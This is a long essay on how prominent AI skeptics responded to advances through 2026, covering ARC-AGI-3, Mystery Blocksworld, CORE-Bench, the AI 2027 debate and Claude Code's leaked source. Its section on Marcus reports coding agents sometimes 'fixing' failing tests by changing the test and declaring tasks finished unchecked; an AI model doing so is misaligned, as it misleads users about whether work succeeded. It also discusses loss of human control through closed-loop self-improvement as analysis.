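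Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize would not call Astra AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. It also believes a real AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra fell well short.

The results weaken the suspicion of coaching but don't remove it. If high scores on the grid puzzles had come only from training on similar puzzles, models should have stayed near zero for at least a while after the format changed, and they did, for a few months. OpenAI could have trained Astra on imitations of the 25 official games that are public, and outsiders can't check whether it did. But the private games are harder and deliberately different, so Astra would still have had to apply that training to unfamiliar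 rules.

### Kambhampati's blocks

Kambhampati comes from automated planning, one of the oldest branches of AI. In a Blocksworld problem, a hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table. Suppose block B sits on block A, and the goal is to put A on B. The hand must unstack B from A, put B down, pick up A and stack it on B. Every action has conditions. To pick up A, for example, the hand must be empty and A must have nothing on top of it. Conventional planning programs have solved such problems for decades.

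In 2022 Kambhampati's group released PlanBench, a benchmark that contains ordinary Blocksworld problems and a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises them by changing only the names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast", so the plan above reads feast, succumb, attack, overcome. The problem still includes every rule. A program that works from the rules does equally well on both versions, but one that relies on remembered text about blocks should do much worse on the disguised one.

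Standard language models did much worse than OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1-preview. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported the figures in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, which appeared in September 2024, days after o1-preview's release. On 600 ordinary problems, the best standard model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%, while o1-preview solved 97.8%. On the disguised problems, no standard model reached 5%, while o1-preview solved 52.8%.

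The paper called this a "quantum improvement" and added that o1 was still far from mastering the benchmark. On problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1's success rate fell to about 24%. It recognized only 27% of impossible problems as impossible, and for more than half of them it wrote a complete plan that could not work. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved each of the standard problems in a fraction of a second. Unlike o1, planning programs can also guarantee that their plans are valid.

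Kambhampati's concession was therefore about a measured capability. He had argued earlier in 2024 that language models cannot plan or check plans on their own, and that they should propose plans for a separate program to verify. In the o1 paper, he kept that claim for plain language models and classed o1 as a "large reasoning model", the LRM of the title. Like Chollet, he could accept the new result without giving up his earlier claim. The test results supported the distinction, since the two kinds of model scored almost 50 points apart on the disguised problems.

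Later models narrowed the gap again. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA when the problems used ordinary names. Disguising the names still lowered every language model's score, so the weakness Kambhampati built his test to detect remained, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

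His remaining objection concerns how people interpret the intermediate text that reasoning models write. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), he and his colleagues warned against treating this text as a record of thought. It looks like a person's written reasoning because developers train models on text of that kind, and it may help a model reach the right answer without explaining how the model got there. Stechly and others in his group supported the warning with an experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small models to find routes through mazes, some with correct search records and others with records from different mazes. The models trained with mismatched records found routes about as well as those trained with correct ones.

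The experiment used small models on one narrow task, so it does not establish that a large commercial model's written reasoning is equally meaningless. It does show that a correct answer is weak evidence for the sensible-looking explanation that comes with it. This does not invalidate the scores, because a model can produce a correct plan for reasons that its text does not give.

### Whether the goalposts moved

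ARC-AGI has had three versions in seven years. When models did well on the first two, the foundation said the models were not yet AGI and released a harder version. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap it measures as "definitionally a moving target". Someone who saw o3 pass a test with "AGI" in its name could reasonably conclude that no score would satisfy its creators. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related concern that the benchmark's creators keep substantial control over its design and revision.

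Chollet expressed reservations about his test before any language model was near a passing score. In June 2024 he told Patel that he planned a second version, that the first had flaws and redundant puzzles, and that even a legitimate solution would probably not be AGI in itself. Kambhampati's record is a little more mixed. PlanBench included disguised problems from the beginning, but the o1 evaluation added longer and impossible problems just as the ordinary ones became too easy.

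Replacing a test also has a practical purpose, and is no more suspicious than writing new questions for next year's exam. A test samples only a small part of what its author cares about, so it becomes less informative as developers learn what is on it. Public puzzles end up in training data, and companies have a strong incentive to prepare for a famous benchmark. For that reason, the foundation made only 25 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 public. In the previous version, it had published about ten times as many puzzles as it kept private.

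But if, as this reply holds, passing one version shows only that a system is good at that version, then failing it also shows less. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the ARC approach may measure aptitude for a particular class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. In the spring of 2026, models that were already writing much of the world's new software scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a poor guide to what they could do at work. A skeptic who cited that result as evidence of a deep deficiency should give the same weight to Astra's score.

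In the o3 announcement, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI, and he has not changed this criterion since. The first version of his test lasted five years before o3, the second about sixteen months before scores passed 90%, and the third about six months before Astra reached 99.9% in the adapter. These are only three intervals, and the third has not ended if only the Standard harness counts, but they suggest that such tasks are getting harder to find.

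The next version of ARC-AGI will show whether Chollet keeps ordinary people as the standard. ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, and Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already refers to an ARC-AGI-4 about open-ended innovation. Ordinary people do not find it easy to invent something important or improve an AI system. If ARC Prize makes those abilities the new requirement for AGI, it will have dropped the comparison on which Chollet built the series, and the charge of moving the goalposts will be much harder to answer.

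## Narayanan and Kapoor: fast capability progress inside a slow-impact theory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made claims about what society would do with language models, whereas Chollet and Kambhampati made claims about what the models could not do. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected the largest economic effects to take decades, however quickly the models improved, so they could accept almost any advance in capability without changing their position. They had also built CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents, which Kapoor declared solved about fifteen months after its release.

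### Four stages and what slows them

In the slides that set out his four stages, Narayanan also gave each one its own measure and its own obstacles, roughly as follows:

| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Applications | Studies of whether a product helps people do their work | A capable product may still be unreliable |
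| Early adoption | Surveys | Users have to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

A fast first stage does little to speed up the others. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, with self-driving cars. In both cases, better performance produced better data, which improved performance further. AlphaZero took a few hours because it could play against itself as fast as its computers allowed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving.

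Their example for the last stage is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity. Factory owners first put electric power where the steam engine had been and gained little. They gained much more once they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

From the start, Narayanan and Kapoor called technical advances in AI rapid and accepted that capabilities would probably keep increasing indefinitely. They wrote that their argument would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeated this point in September 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people and interest in their essay had surged. They found the surge strange because they had never predicted that capabilities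 would plateau, so a weak release did not support their argument and a breakthrough the next day would not have undermined it.

One of Narayanan's examples supports the theory less than he suggested. About a year after the first reasoning models came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. O'Reilly quoted him citing this as evidence that changes in users' habits and skills are "the real bottleneck". But GPT-5 then started choosing between models automatically, and the guide acknowledged that the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Much of the delay had come from the product's design, which could be changed in a single update.

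A theory like this is hard to refute, but Narayanan and Kapoor made two narrower predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They doubted that a persuasion test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity revealed much, since people often donate voluntarily. An AI that raised more money than skilled human fundraisers would therefore not clearly prove them wrong.

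### Larger concessions, but no admission of surprise

In their main statements between April 2025 and September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor did not clearly admit that AI capabilities had advanced faster than they expected, though either of them may have said so in an interview or a passing post. They did admit surprise at other things. They wrote in the guide that the influence of their essay "caught us off guard", and Kapoor was surprised by how much one model's CORE-Bench score depended on the software around it.

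Narayanan came closest in his ICML keynote of July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*. He and Kapoor had been writing about how lawyers and journalists should adapt to AI, and he found it perhaps ironic that programmers and AI researchers had faced the question first. His remark was about who had to adapt first, not how fast he had expected the models to improve.

Their concessions about AI's capabilities did grow. In the 2025 essay, they described AI's effect on real-world software engineering as hard to measure but apparently modest. In the keynote, Narayanan said coding agents had been very influential in his audience's work. He also agreed in one sense with people who say AGI is already here. He said existing models were capable enough to transform the economy, even if they never improved, once people had spent a couple of decades making them reliable, connecting them to other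 systems and revising regulations. By September 2026, he accepted that many companies and teams had basically reached the point where AI writes all their code.

"We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told the ICML audience, pointing out that the essay compares AI to the industrial revolution. That fairly describes their views on AI's eventual importance, but they had also questioned how long the current method of improving models could continue. A June 2024 essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, is titled "AI scaling myths" and subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." (Scaling means making models larger and training them on more data.) The subtitle gives no date, so later progress has not contradicted it or required them to retract it.

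### How Kapoor's team declared its own test solved

Narayanan and Kapoor introduced CORE-Bench in their newsletter in September 2024 to test whether AI agents could reproduce the results of published research. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives a paper's code and has to install the other software it needs, run it, read the output and figures, and answer questions about the results. The papers come from computer science, social science and medicine. People find this work tedious because old code often depends on particular versions of other programs.

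The team ran every task by hand three times before including it. These runs confirmed that the task was possible and showed how much the answers varied, so that the automatic grader could accept small differences. At the time, the best agent solved about 20% of the tasks, but the team set aside a second, private collection of papers to use once an agent passed 80%. They evidently thought such a score was possible, but the plan does not show how soon they expected it.

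In late November 2025, the team tested Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, with its standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 scored 42%, below the 51% that the older Opus 4.1 had reached. Nicholas Carlini, who had announced his move to Anthropic earlier that year, then told the team that the same model did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team spent three days checking his results. On 3 December, Kapoor (2025) published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, with these scores for four Claude models:

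| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The 78% for Opus 4.5 still included grading errors. Some papers' code gives the same result on every run, and for these the grader rejected answers that differed only by tiny rounding errors. Other questions were vague enough to allow more than one reasonable answer, and in some cases the agent used a correct method that the makers had not foreseen. Kapoor's team checked the answers by hand and accepted those of Opus 4.5 on eight affected tasks. They removed a ninth task because its code needed data from a web address that no longer worked. After these changes, Opus 4.5 failed two tasks and scored 95%.

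These errors had been hard to notice while agents were failing most tasks. Kapoor wrote that his team "didn't anticipate" agents solving tasks in other valid ways, a small admission of surprise about how the agents worked. He declared the benchmark solved because 95% was close to the maximum and well above the 80% threshold the team had set for moving on.

Each table entry comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so a gap of a few points could be luck. But the change of scaffold that raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% made a difference of 16 tasks, which luck is unlikely to explain. The regraded score of 95% cannot be compared with the rest of the table, because the leaderboard lists a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5, and other agents may have lost points to the same errors.

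Kapoor did not know why Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 so much when Opus 4.1 did worse with it than with CORE-Agent. He suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. His team had assumed that it could compare models fairly by putting them all in the same scaffold. It had always known this might stop being true, and Kapoor now thought it might have.

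The episode is mixed evidence for the normal-technology theory. The model was the same in both tests, so the improvement came from the software around it, as one would expect if products matter as much as models. The "bitter lesson" is the observation that general methods backed by more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted it for AI methods but wrote that in product development it had "never been even close to true". On CORE-Bench, however, a scaffold built on a general coding agent beat one that researchers had designed for the task. A test with clear answers is very different from a finished product, but this is some evidence that stronger models will need less custom software than the essay suggested.

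Kapoor noted that reproducing research outside the benchmark might be harder, because his team had chosen only papers whose code ran in less than 45 minutes and had asked about particular results instead of whole papers. He planned to open the private collection next and then try reproducing real papers on a large scale. In his announcement, Kapoor clearly conceded that agents had become more capable, but he did not retract an earlier claim, since his team had never said that agents would fail the benchmark.

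### What they agreed with the authors of AI 2027

The month before, Narayanan and Kapoor had published a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Carlini and an *AI 2027* author spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To everyone's surprise, they found none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of the statement, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

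The statement relies on the idea of *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply. The authors agreed on eleven points. Five are about what to expect:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
- Strong AGI would not be normal if it came in the near future.
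- AI systems will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
- They may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The other six are mostly about policy. The authors agreed that nobody has solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend) and that current systems should not control anything critical. They wanted more transparency and outside auditing from AI companies, and more technical expertise in government. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, but that a secret burst of very rapid AI progress would be dangerous.

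The point about benchmarks helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor showed no surprise later. They had already agreed in print, before the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, that AI systems might outscore the best people even on that benchmark by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in the adapter came earlier than that.

Another shared forecast has held up less well. The authors expected that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently. Three months after they made this forecast, Claude found its recipe for the odd sizes of Knuth's problem. The discovery was not fully independent, because Claude had human help, but it came three years before the forecast's date.

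The two camps continued to disagree about several forecasts:

- The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it anytime soon. They thought nobody could build it in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world.
- Narayanan and Kapoor expected that people would outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least another fifty years. They thought high benchmark scores reveal little about whether a job is easy to automate. The *AI 2027* authors accepted that there is a gap but thought it smaller, and they treated some benchmarks as important evidence of how close automated AI research is.
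- The *AI 2027* authors thought that failures on simple tasks, such as booking a flight, would probably disappear within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer.

The median forecasts behind *AI 2027* had also moved. They were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario was published in April 2025, and each slipped by two to four years over the next seven months. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. This is a much clearer test than anything in the original essay, though the two sides could still argue about whether a given system qualifies as strong AGI.

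### Recursive self-improvement

Both camps knew that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, might bring about strong AGI that quickly. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave this possibility one short paragraph. They accepted that it might speed up progress in AI methods without limit, but they thought it more likely that research would gradually become more automated.

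*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called self-improvement "our key point of disagreement" and complained that the essay treated it as a side issue. The group expected AI companies to be among the most important early users of advanced AI. These companies face little regulation and are very good at using their own products, so the obstacles that slow down a hospital would hardly affect them. Better models would speed up their research, which would lead to still better models. Once they had systems far more capable than people, the companies could use them to overcome the remaining obstacles, including slow bureaucracies.

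The *AI 2027* team also objected to the comparison with self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning from the real world does not have to take decades. Current AI systems probably take so long because they need much more data than people do, and the team saw no reason why future systems would need as much. The team also did not think its forecast required a sudden jump, since steady exponential growth can become overwhelming too.

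Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the September 2025 guide. They admitted that they could have been more explicit, but said that self-improvement was not the crux for them. They argued that an AI system that improves its own design still cannot remove obstacles outside it, such as the time it takes to test a product on real people or to change an institution. They also thought the AI community was nowhere close to achieving self-improvement. But they acknowledged that "our whole thesis might be wrong", a phrase the joint statement later repeated, and that this was more likely if someone did achieve self-improvement.

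By July 2026, Narayanan had made this qualification part of the thesis. In his keynote, he named self-improvement as a possible source of the discontinuity that might invalidate the framework. This exception makes the thesis weaker than it was in the original essay. If the argument holds however fast AI methods progress, it should not need an exception for a process that only speeds up that progress. Narayanan did not present the new wording as a correction or retract any particular forecast, but he did acknowledge more possibility that he could be wrong.

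He still doubted that self-improvement would have the effects many people expect. He argued that people often conflate recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and that achieving one doesn't automatically bring the others. At one extreme, recursive self-improvement means that an AI system tries many small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, which he considered little more than an automated search for better settings. At the other, the system replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He thought the near future might bring large gains in speed and efficiency, which a program can check, but that creativity would be much harder to automate because nobody knows how to test for it.

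His best example of an outside obstacle is medicine, where trials of a new treatment often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. A cleverer AI might choose better drugs to test, but it could not make patients show long-term effects sooner. His other main example, that no one can predict the weather precisely a year ahead, is less convincing because it shows only that some tasks have firm limits, while Narayanan claimed that people are already close to the limit in a surprising number of tasks.

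The *AI 2027* team had made much the same objection about political forecasting. The best human forecasters had repeatedly improved on earlier records, and the team saw no reason to assume the latest record was the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant a fixed biological limit, since people get better as their data and tools improve, and AI is one of those tools. They thought forecasting differs from chess because huge amounts of computing add little once a trained team has good data. Neither side offered measurements that would settle this.

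### Anthropic's automation figures

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic classes such work as automation level 4 and used its own models to make the ratings. None of the work had yet reached level 5, which seems to mean that AI completes tasks with full autonomy.

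Narayanan welcomed the publication in a Substack note but disagreed with people who concluded from it that an intelligence explosion was near. He distinguished handing a task to AI from automating the task, and automating tasks from automating the whole research process. He argued that even a fully automated process need not speed up progress, and that faster progress need not lead to recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

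His first piece of evidence was software engineering, where companies still needed engineers after AI had begun to write nearly all their code. He and Kapoor had published an essay on the subject in June. He also warned of what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He expected people to keep the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, even if AI could do every task that anyone can define.

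That remaining work limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI cuts the time for half of a project to nothing and people take as long as before over the other half, the project finishes twice as fast. If people still do a tenth of the original work, it finishes ten times as fast, and if they do a hundredth, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, as the human share approaches zero. A figure of 26% therefore cannot settle which camp is right, even if every task Claude led took no time at all. Both camps had already agreed in the joint statement that partial automation would speed up research without transforming it, because some other part of the process would become the bottleneck.

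The AI Futures Project is right that whether this bottleneck lasts matters more than anything else the two sides dispute. If strong AGI arrives, it will by definition be able to do the work between the tasks as well, and Narayanan's comparison with software engineering will no longer apply. But the forecast in *AI 2027* requires both that automated research lead to much more capable systems and that those systems get past obstacles such as clinical trials and slow institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about the first and still be right about the second, and rapid progress inside the AI companies would settle only the first.

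Narayanan had become more cautious about the first. In August 2026, he and Kapoor reported that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. In the note, he mentioned the agents' weaknesses in creativity and judgment but left them out of his argument because developers might soon overcome them. A year earlier, he and Kapoor had described the field as nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, citing unsolved research problems as a reason.

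He also thought the human bottleneck was desirable because it gives people regular opportunities to check what AI systems are doing. A closed loop in which AI carries out the entire research process could remove those opportunities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) similarly warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Narayanan was glad that OpenAI had said companies should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do so safely. He suggested that governments regulate the closed loop, which he thought was a more important and practical target than the amount of computing power a company uses.

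## Gary Marcus: a major advance, credited to symbolic software

In April 2026, Gary Marcus called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM". Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of deep learning, and his praise surprised some of his readers. He withdrew none of his earlier criticism and saw the advance as support for his own theory. He argued that Anthropic had succeeded by combining a neural network with explicit rules, as he had recommended for 25 years.

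### What he claimed in 2022

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) in the magazine Nautilus eight months before ChatGPT came out. He described deep learning as a technique for recognizing patterns that works best when stakes are low and rough results will do, as when a phone finds a photograph of a rabbit. He doubted that it could produce AI that people can trust to drive a car or make a diagnosis. He wanted to combine neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logic, an approach called neurosymbolic AI, and he acknowledged that purely symbolic systems had done poorly at recognizing images and speech.

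Marcus says that to manipulate symbols, a system needs codes that stand for things and general operations that work on those codes, as in algebra. If x = y + 2 and y is 12, the system binds y to 12 and finds that x is 14. The operation works for any value of y, however unusual, whereas a network that has learned from examples may fail on cases unlike those examples.

He gave four reasons for hybrids. Much human knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, and he thought it foolish to make a network relearn it all. Deep learning still struggled with arithmetic. Symbols were better suited to complex reasoning, large databases and formal verification. And nobody could look inside a network to find out why it had made a decision. He also pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries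 by 3 to 1.

Many of Marcus's examples of failure came from GPT-3. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given it a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." A team that had briefly considered GPT-3 as a counselor found that it could encourage suicide. Marcus also listed toxic language, invented facts and an inability to combine information from basic web searches. Outside language, an image classifier had labeled an apple an iPod because of a paper sign, and a Tesla had failed to recognize a person holding up a stop sign.

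His text was more cautious than the forecast in his title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning," perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He cited research in which larger models had begun to falter on some measures, such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also objected that the link between size and performance was only an observed trend, which might not last, and that it applied to predicting words rather than understanding them.

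### How the essay has aged

Most items on his list are anecdotes without an error rate, so nobody can score them exactly. The juice question is also a poor test now, because Davis and Marcus published it in 2020 and later models may have trained on it.

Mathematics is the clearest example of a weakness that later systems overcame. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reported OpenAI's figure of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult problems. Claude had found its recipe for Knuth's cube earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra can also research a topic online, which was well beyond the GPT-3 that Marcus described. Marcus can claim part of this progress as support for his view, since a model that writes and runs a program to do its calculations is a hybrid in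 his sense.

AI systems have become more reliable, but they still fail. A columnist who builds AI systems for companies wrote in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) that agents used to declare a task finished without checking it, forget the middle of long jobs and fail to recover when a tool returned an error. All three faults had lessened, but none had disappeared. Models still invent facts. Their internal workings also remain hard to understand, and Kambhampati's warning about treating a model's written steps as its reasoning applies here too. The examples from driving and medical imaging concern other kinds of system, so better language models do not resolve the problems they raise.

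The suggestion that returns might already be diminishing has not held up well. As one of Marcus's readers pointed out, GPT-4 came out about a year after the essay and was a significant advance over GPT-3. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That fairly describes much of his argument but omits what he wrote about the near future. He had hedged that passage with "may" and "perhaps", however, so he had little to retract later.

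### The argument from the leaked code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. A routine update had included a file for internal debugging (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). The leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files (Nolan, 2026).

*Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak*, an analysis by the developer johnson00111, described the usual coding-agent loop, with 23 security checks before the software runs any command on the user's computer.

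In his essay *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus singled out Claude Code's print.ts, which he called a 3,167-line kernel and described as largely one big IF-THEN conditional. It had 486 branch points, where the program chooses between paths, and 12 levels of nesting. He thought the founders of symbolic AI, such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, would have recognized it instantly. He inferred that Anthropic had found language models too erratic to trust where a pattern has to be exactly right. He concluded that Claude Code was neurosymbolic and called its success a "massive vindication" for himself and hundreds of other researchers.

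Marcus made the same argument in an X post reproduced by TraeAI, counting 53 symbolic tools and treating all 500,000 lines as symbolic code. In the post, he called Claude Code the biggest advance since GPT-4, a smaller claim than the one in his essay.

He qualified his praise, writing in the essay that Claude Code "ain't perfect, or even close". In a follow-up, *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he wrote that the tool seemed genuinely impressive to him and to friends he trusted, but that it still made plenty of mistakes, could not be trusted and was obviously not AGI.

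Marcus treated the code as a vindication, although the article he linked to, Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, presented the 3,167 lines as a single function and an example of bad engineering. He agreed in a footnote that the symbolic part was "a mess". A large number of branches shows that code is tangled, but not how much worse the product would be without that code, and Marcus's essay contains no measurements of how well Claude Code performs.

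### Whether control code is neurosymbolic AI

Claude Code fits the definition Marcus gave in 2022 because its control code applies general operations to variables. But he had also written that virtually all the world's software works this way, so the definition covers any product that puts ordinary code around a neural network.

Several of Marcus's readers objected to this standard. One remarked that it would make even the username and password check at ChatGPT's login neurosymbolic. Another recalled that OpenAI had used simple text matching to screen GPT-3's output. If such code is enough, GPT-3 was already part of a neurosymbolic system in 2022, when Marcus was using it to illustrate the failings of deep learning. The label would then apply to both GPT-3 and the product he praises, so it cannot explain why that product is better.

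A stricter definition would require the symbolic part to do some of the reasoning. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and one of Marcus's examples from 2022, meets this definition by combining a neural network with a symbolic search through possible moves. The expert systems of the 1980s met the symbolic half of it because their rules contained a specialist's knowledge. Most of Claude Code's software neither performs that kind of search nor contains that kind of knowledge. According to the Infobae column, the model now supplies the knowledge, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. AkitaOnRails (2026), a developer's blog, noted that Claude Code treats even its saved notes as hints that may be wrong and relies on the model to check them.

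Marcus's case is stronger for the programs that a coding agent runs, such as compilers and tests. A compiler (which translates code into a form the computer can execute) rejects a faulty line every time, and a test gives the same result however confident the model sounds. These exact, rule-based systems do part of the reasoning about whether a program works. The model can still get around them, and one reader, evidently a programmer, complained that an agent will sometimes "fix" a failing test by changing the test. Compilers and tests are also decades old, so the new development in 2025 and 2026 was a model that could use them well.

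Marcus had earlier called for more than this. His 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, is about rules that operate within thought itself, which are very different from software that grants or refuses permission to delete a file. By his own account, his 2020 article "The Next Decade in AI" treated hybrids as a starting point and called for systems built on knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. In April he wrote that Claude Code had fulfilled one of the article's four parts and that the other three would follow.

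Marcus appears to have answered his critics in the comments. He was puzzled that so many had overlooked his line about Claude Code being far from perfect, and he called it an important step "with many more to go". One reader, who had worked on symbolic AI since the 1970s, thought it had achieved little. Marcus replied that he was not advocating symbolic AI by itself, and that people had attacked him for 25 years for saying deep learning was not enough.

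This does not answer the objection about GPT-3, but it has some force against his old opponents. In his 2022 essay, Marcus complained that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, had told European leaders that further investment in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake". Claude Code counts against the view that symbols should play no role, but the leaked code is compatible with better networks having caused most of the recent progress.

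### The model or the scaffold

Marcus also claimed, "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." The leak could not establish this because it contained the scaffold but not the model. The Infobae column cites a study by researchers in Abu Dhabi and London, who estimated that 98.4% of the leaked code is infrastructure around a simple loop. That is a share of the lines of code, and a neural network does not consist of lines of code, so the figure does not measure how much the scaffold and the model each contribute.

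A better approach is to change only the model or only the software. OpenAI published such a comparison in August 2024, when it wanted a model to give its answers in an exact format. Training alone got the model to 93% on OpenAI's test, and adding a programmed rule that blocked any other format brought it to 100%. The symbolic rule did something that training had not, but it controls only the format of an answer, not whether the answer is true.

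Larger gains from software have appeared on harder tests. Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from 63.9% to 99.1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it moved from the Standard harness to the adapter. These results support the view in eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* that companies now compete over harnesses as well as models. They support Marcus's theory much less, because it attributes the gain to symbolic rules, and comparing whole scaffolds cannot isolate the effect of those rules. The adapter lets a network remember its reasoning, which is good software design but does not make symbolic rules do the reasoning.

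Changing the model while keeping the software fixed also makes a large difference. According to Infobae, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the minimal harness rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. Better scaffolding cannot explain that rise, but the comparison does not show that model size explains it either, because newer models are also trained differently. Marcus could add that reasoning models are trained using programs that check answers, so symbolic software helps produce the network itself. That would be a more interesting version of his theory, but it differs from the one he based on the leaked code.

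The two effects also depend on each other. Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench but made Opus 4.1 slightly worse, so the scaffold doesn't add a fixed number of points. If a company trains a model to work inside its own scaffold, as Kapoor suspected Anthropic had done, then testing that model in different software partly measures how well the model and the software fit together. In that case, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

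The timing of the advance in coding agents suggests that the model deserves the credit more than the symbolic software. In his follow-up essay, Marcus praised Claude Code "in particular version 4.6", but 4.6 is the number of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. People used Claude Code with weaker models in 2025 and got less impressive results. The Infobae columnist remembers that until that year, a model running in a loop would lose track of its task within ten steps, so his team wrote rules for every case and used the model only for small jobs such as drafting text.

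Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model, as one would expect if the models were taking over work the software used to do. But apart from the visual interface, nearly everything that remained was security, permissions and automatic checks on the code. These are hard rules, and Marcus is right that a company would be unwise to replace them with instructions to a language model.

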